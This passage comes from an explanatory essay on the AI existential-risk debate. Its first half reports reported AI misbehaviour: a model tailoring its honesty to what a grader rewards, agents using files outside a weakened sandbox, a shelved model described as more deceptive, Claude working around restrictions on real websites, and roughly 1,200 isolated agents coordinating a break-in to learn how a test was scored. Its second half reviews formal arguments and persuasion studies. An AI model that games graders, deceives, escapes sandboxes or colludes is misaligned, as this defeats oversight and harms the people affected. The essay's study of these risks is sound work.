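The late version was very honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and hardly ever honest when it believed the reverse. It did not do what it thought the company's leaders wanted in either case. The same trend appeared on average across 14 sets of tasks involving trivial matters of programming style, though it was stronger in some sets than in others. The researchers also tested a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and found an average shift towards the grader of 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 points in a copy trained to cheat on tests.

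This is much better evidence than a parable, but nobody outside OpenAI uses a version of o3 without safety training, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after training with automatic graders.

The result doesn't fit either side's account well. Yudkowsky and Soares predict drives too strange for anyone to guess, but wanting a high score is one of the first drives anyone would guess. Barnett and colleagues say that you get what you train for, and in a sense OpenAI did. It trained the model to satisfy a grader, and the model learned to try to satisfy graders, which was not what OpenAI wanted. A machine like that would be safe as long as its grader was accurate and in charge. Højmark and colleagues point out that nobody knows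 what it would do with no grader present, and that it might eventually try to seize control of the reward.

### Why a trait spreads

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training by reward. They tested it on several models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

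Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of practice, split evenly among the kinds of task it is trained on. If there are ten kinds, a habit that helps with only one of them gets about 1,000 rounds in which to grow. If there are a thousand kinds, it gets about ten rounds. But the habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in all 10,000 rounds, however many kinds of task there are. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

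Trying to do what the user really wants would also work on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't make training favour reward-seeking. The reward-seeker's advantage comes from grading mistakes, because it scores higher whenever the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Better graders should reduce that advantage, which gives developers something definite to work on. This also suggests that a wider range of training won't be enough by itself.

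Developers can also reward good character directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved models' behaviour on several other tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with a small open model after about 51,000 practice attempts. The model behaved better in areas the training hadn't covered and became harder to corrupt by telling it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less, which the researchers attribute to the quality of their training examples and to newer models having less room for improvement.

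Good behaviour spread beyond the cases that researchers had rewarded, as Barnett would expect. But a skilled reward-seeker might also do well on those tests, so the experiment would be worth repeating with Højmark and colleagues' method.

### Better and worse models

The companies' own tests show both progress and setbacks. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had done so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent. People who trust in gradual correction predict improvements like this.

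But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. An early version considered this possibility in 96 per cent of the cases examined by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research had the same difficulty in September 2025, when it worked with OpenAI on training models not to pursue hidden aims. The training greatly reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, but the models also got better at recognising tests, which made the improvement hard to interpret. A fall from 39 to 3 per cent is good news either way, but nobody can say how much of it would remain if the model were sure it was unobserved.

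New models aren't always better, either. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month before its planned release because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

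Optimists can fairly say that OpenAI's tests worked, and that the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Pessimists answer that one of the most experienced developers in the world tried to make a well-behaved model and failed. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report one of Claude's actions, so correcting problems as they appear can be slow even when a company is looking for them.

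### Experiments and the short argument

When Yudkowsky wrote to Caplan in 2016, the short argument's premise that we don't know how to control such machines was mostly a prediction. Experiments now provide direct evidence for it, at least for current methods, and readers can judge that evidence without thinking about gorillas or aliens. The experiments therefore support the part of the argument that everyday reasoning supported least.

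Experiments can't replace technical argument, because no researcher has tested a system that could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Anyone who concludes that a system would take over the world because it broke a promise to please its grader has to rely on further claims about power and about what a machine would do once nobody could correct it. An optimist who concludes from a 3 per cent failure rate that a superintelligence would be safe needs just as much reasoning of that kind.

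Goals that follow what the grader rewards, and good habits that sometimes spread, don't look like random draws from all possible goals, so it is harder to be nearly certain of catastrophe. But the claim that catastrophe is likely enough to act on requires only the premise that developers can't yet reliably give a machine the goals they intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to admitting this by holding back a model and taking others off the internet.

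## How the two sides answer each other

Sceptics asked for a clear statement of the case for danger long before anyone could run experiments like these. Caplan asked in 2016 and Cowen in 2023, and others had asked before them. The replies have included essays, a numbered list of premises and eventually a book. Several researchers have measured how much such replies change people's minds.

### Three requests

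Robin Hanson, the economist who Caplan thought had won the debate about speed, responded to Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog post titled "What Core Argument?". He complained that people kept telling him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but he didn't find much there. He took the claim to be that a single AI might go from being unimportant to being able to take over the world in about a week. He guessed that its abilities would have to double some 60 times, or about once every three hours. Yudkowsky supported the claim partly by arguing that a machine that improves itself also gets better at improving itself. Hanson replied that in any real system dozens of things speed each other up or hold each other back, and the total usually grows at a steady rate. A calculation can easily show explosive growth if it includes only two things that help each other and ignores the rest.

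Hanson objected to the assumption that AI would improve rapidly, but many later versions of the argument don't rely on it. For example, the aliens in Dynomight's version don't become more intelligent after they land.

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a machine with general intelligence himself, wrote about what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then known. The idea was that anyone who built such a machine without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel couldn't find a full written argument for this, so he put one together from essays and conversations:

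1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about us.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once a machine is clever enough, it will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. Unless its makers have proved it friendly, the result will probably not respect our right to exist.

Goertzel accepted the first step but thought it irrelevant, because nobody was going to pick a mind at random. Belrose and Pope supported the same reply with experiments fourteen years later. Goertzel also agreed that advanced AI carried serious risks. He rejected the claim that disaster was nearly certain, but he could have accepted any of the weaker conclusions.

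David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made the request most precisely in 2023. He wanted a standard source for the argument, preferably laid out "with premises and a conclusion". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). It concerns "STEM-level" AI, meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. In paraphrase, its five premises are:

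1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, a STEM-level AI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake will want to kill all humans if it can.
2. Without a breakthrough, STEM-level AIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without a breakthrough, or worldwide coordination, developers will soon make these AIs powerful enough to understand their situation and kill everyone.
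4. If both a breakthrough and coordination are very unlikely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early STEM-level AI will kill everyone.
5. Both are very unlikely to come in time.

Early STEM-level AI will therefore very probably kill everyone. "Early" means built within five years of some developer correctly seeing that it could have a working system within a year.

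Nothing in the list requires mathematics, and the list makes it easy to see where the two sides disagree. Thorstad disputes the first premise, and Barnett and colleagues dispute the second. Bensinger himself points out that the first premise requires more than ordinary instrumental convergence, because a wide variety of goals would have to give a machine reason to kill everyone when it got the chance.

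The list is much less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the premises are true. Bensinger mostly supports them with links to earlier essays and dialogues, and he knows of no good source that fully captures MIRI's reasons for expecting such machines to have goals. On why alignment looks hard, he quotes Nate Soares, whose main reason is that "this has been my experience from actually working on these problems". That is a reasonable basis for Soares's own worry, but nobody else can check it. The premises also have to be very secure to support a conclusion this strong. The fourth only connects the others, but someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the remaining four, given the ones before it, can be only about 66 per cent sure that all four are true.

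Bensinger called the argument "artificially structured" because he doesn't think anyone came to expect disaster by this route. He says the real grounds are "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and that the evidence that mattered most varies from person to person and is hard to draw out. It is reasonable to believe something for many separate reasons. Doctors accept that smoking causes cancer without a five-step proof, but they can list their studies and say how strong each one is, so a critic knows what to refute. If every worried person has different grounds and finds them hard to state, a critic can refute one set and change hardly anyone's mind.

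### One book, two complaints

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to make the case to people with no technical background. Barnett and colleagues, as reported above, wanted more technical evidence. Stephen Marche, reviewing it for the New York Times, lost patience with the storytelling and its "unspooling tangents". None of them was convinced, but a shorter, plainer book would have addressed Marche's complaint while giving Barnett and colleagues more reason for theirs.

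Yudkowsky and Soares put many of their answers to objections in the online supplement, so people who read only the book miss much of their case. The book's parables, such as the story of Mink, aren't evidence, but they might be what persuades people. To find out, someone has to ask readers for their views before and after reading.

### Newcomers and experts

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute summary of the book at a public event at Harvard. The physicist Greg Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) asked the audience before and after the event to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89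 answered both times, and their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

| How much they knew already | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the estimates that better-informed people and newcomers arrived with. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the better-informed people had heard the argument before, because if it had worried them then, they should have arrived with higher estimates. The case may be most convincing before people have heard the replies to it. But the numbers are very small, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Soares also both gave the talk and helped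 write the study, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title aren't typical. When researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5 per cent.

AI specialists who know more about AI safety seem to be more worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning and asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third said the same even of the alignment problem. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

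Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but people who are already worried have more reason to study AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in the subject, and about nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't reply. The link between knowledge and scepticism is also weak. How well people knew instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether they thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

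Another of the survey's results supports the view that people can do without the terminology. Although most of the specialists hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51 per cent agreed with something close to the idea it names, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Their agreement doesn't show that they had good reasons for it.

Field also gave each specialist one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell and a dramatic scenario set in the near future, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None changed the specialists' views by a statistically significant amount.

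### Does the wording matter?

Scott Alexander ran a larger comparison in 2016 and published it on his earlier blog as *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He asked roughly three thousand readers to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four were introductions to AI risk: a popular one from the website Wait But Why, a list of questions and answers by Alexander himself, a formal essay by Lyle Cantor, and one by Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation.

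People's concern about AI rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. The four real essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but the differences among them could have been due to chance. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Concern rose by 0.8 points among people who had known little about the subject, not much more than among everyone else.

Cantor's essay, the most academic in style, annoyed several readers. One asked how an ordinary person was supposed to understand a sentence about "von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics". Another gave up when Cantor wrongly told her what she was thinking about paperclips. In its defence, the essay was only slightly less persuasive than the others at about a fifth of their length. Alexander's readers were unusual, since they liked long essays and 60 per cent of them already knew the debate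 fairly well. One of them suggested that people might have been raising their scores out of politeness to Alexander.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the narrower question of whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions of it. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI in one of two versions. One version used human terms, for example that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference.

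Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe and came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely if people's views had shifted than if they hadn't. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which would make a small change hard to detect.

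AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) tested the arguments from its earlier *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on members of the American public. Each argument had a few plain steps, and each person read one argument. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Before reading, they gave an average estimate of 24 per cent for the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. Afterwards, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and the rest left it unchanged.

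AI Impacts also included an eleventh argument, whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Like the others, it was introduced as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although only two of the others did less to raise their estimates. In the first small round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

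People may call an argument compelling without responding to anything in it, and whether it leaves them more worried can depend on the text printed below it. This doesn't show that the music argument is sound or that the counterarguments are correct. Likewise, an audience's reaction to an argument for danger doesn't establish whether the argument is good.

The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates. One reader of the post suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the risk of extinction at about 5 per cent, and many people had started with a higher estimate. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people making tools that are too destructive. The idea of AI as a second, cleverer species, which is much like the gorilla problem, was less effective.

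### Eight weeks of discussion

A single essay may be too short to change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* project gave people much longer in April and May 2023, after AI specialists and superforecasters had failed to agree in a 2022 tournament. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, hold video calls and look for the sources of their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31.

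| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

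Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public having begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They agreed almost exactly about how likely very capable AI was, but disagreed about how quickly it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

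The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with several steps were much use for forecasting. The worried group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Each group could therefore understand the other's reasoning without being persuaded by it.

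The definition of catastrophe also matters, because it required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent loss of control wouldn't count by itself. Some sceptics also thought the difference in numbers shouldn't affect what governments do. One said a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high".

Other fields have this problem too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had worked with an opponent whether either of them had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the others said it was complicated.

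People have even less time to change their minds during a public debate. In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued at a Munk Debate in Canada that AI research poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that the audience began 67 per cent in favour and 33 per cent against. According to the organiser, Munk Debates (2023), only 3 per cent changed their opinions, while according to the blog Global Nerdy, LeCun and Mitchell gained 4 per cent and so won. On either figure, nearly two-thirds of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat. The vote is evidence that LeCun and Mitchell were slightly more persuasive that evening, but not that they were right.

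### When something happens

The sceptical forecasters said they would need real demonstrations to change their minds. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap between a worried and a sceptical forecaster only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

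Members of the public seem to respond more strongly to demonstrations. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

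Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests that happened to fall before and after the incident. Engagious, a firm that tests messages, played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women and recorded their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in late July, the script said that people should worry because the heads of AI companies did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, and dangers that had sounded like conjecture began to seem real to the participants. Most hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

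Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the story may not explain all of the improvement. The story also does more to make people take the danger seriously than to show how great the danger is. When agents break rules to find out how a test is scored, their behavior fits the finding that training can teach models to please their graders, but it is far from wanting to take over. Listeners got from rule-breaking to takeover by drawing on films, including *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

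Some campaigners have decided to talk about issues other than existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers think existential risk did badly partly because people are reluctant to think about death, and partly because nothing in ordinary life compares with an AI takeover.

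Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the existential risk is real and is the most important danger, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children because that is more likely to produce laws. The risk is that laws written to protect jobs may do nothing to prevent extinction. But people in the first Engagious round supported measures such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

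A simple analogy can also raise concern without any news. Noah Wilson gave people a three-minute article built on one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a vast company and has to hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. This is hard to compare with the apparently much weaker result for Alexander's long essays, because Wilson asked people whether they had become more concerned, which makes it easy to say yes. Alexander instead compared ratings and used a placebo.

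### Nielsen's three paradoxes

Nobody in these studies produced an argument that settled the matter, and Nielsen doesn't think anybody should expect one. He at first blamed the people making the arguments, but later decided that the problem is the subject itself. He gave three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

The most direct way to show that AI could kill everyone is to describe in detail how it might happen, but a convincing description would help somebody do it. Publishing working instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would prove that the danger was real but make the world far more dangerous. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss them for it. Nielsen sympathises with the critics but thinks the vagueness is "something to celebrate and preserve".

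The second is that a strong enough argument tends to prevent what it predicts. If someone had shown convincingly around 1940 that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. A successful warning therefore leaves no disaster to prove it right, and people may later call it a false alarm, as many did after programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug.

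The third is that any route to disaster that people can describe in detail doesn't need superhuman intelligence. A critic can then ask what superintelligence adds. If the worried person answers that a superintelligence would think of something we can't, the critic will call that an appeal to magic.

As Nielsen says, these obstacles would exist whether the danger was real or "total baloney", so the lack of a decisive argument for danger is not evidence of safety. He thinks they also make it hard to argue well against the danger. An optimist would have to rule out routes to catastrophe that nobody can describe, and can't ask for a list of them without asking for instructions for causing one.

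The paradoxes don't block every kind of evidence. The first is about recipes for destruction, and the experiments on whether models side with their graders strengthened one premise of the case without giving anybody a weapon. The third is serious only if a prediction has to include the details. Most people can be sure of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves will beat them. But they are sure because they have seen it beat stronger players, and nobody has a record of games against a superintelligence.

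Nielsen thinks that, without decisive evidence, many people choose their position by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". The Forecasting Research Institute found that, for both of its groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. This could reflect loyalty to the tribe, which would fit Nielsen's view, but the organisers think it more likely that people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence.
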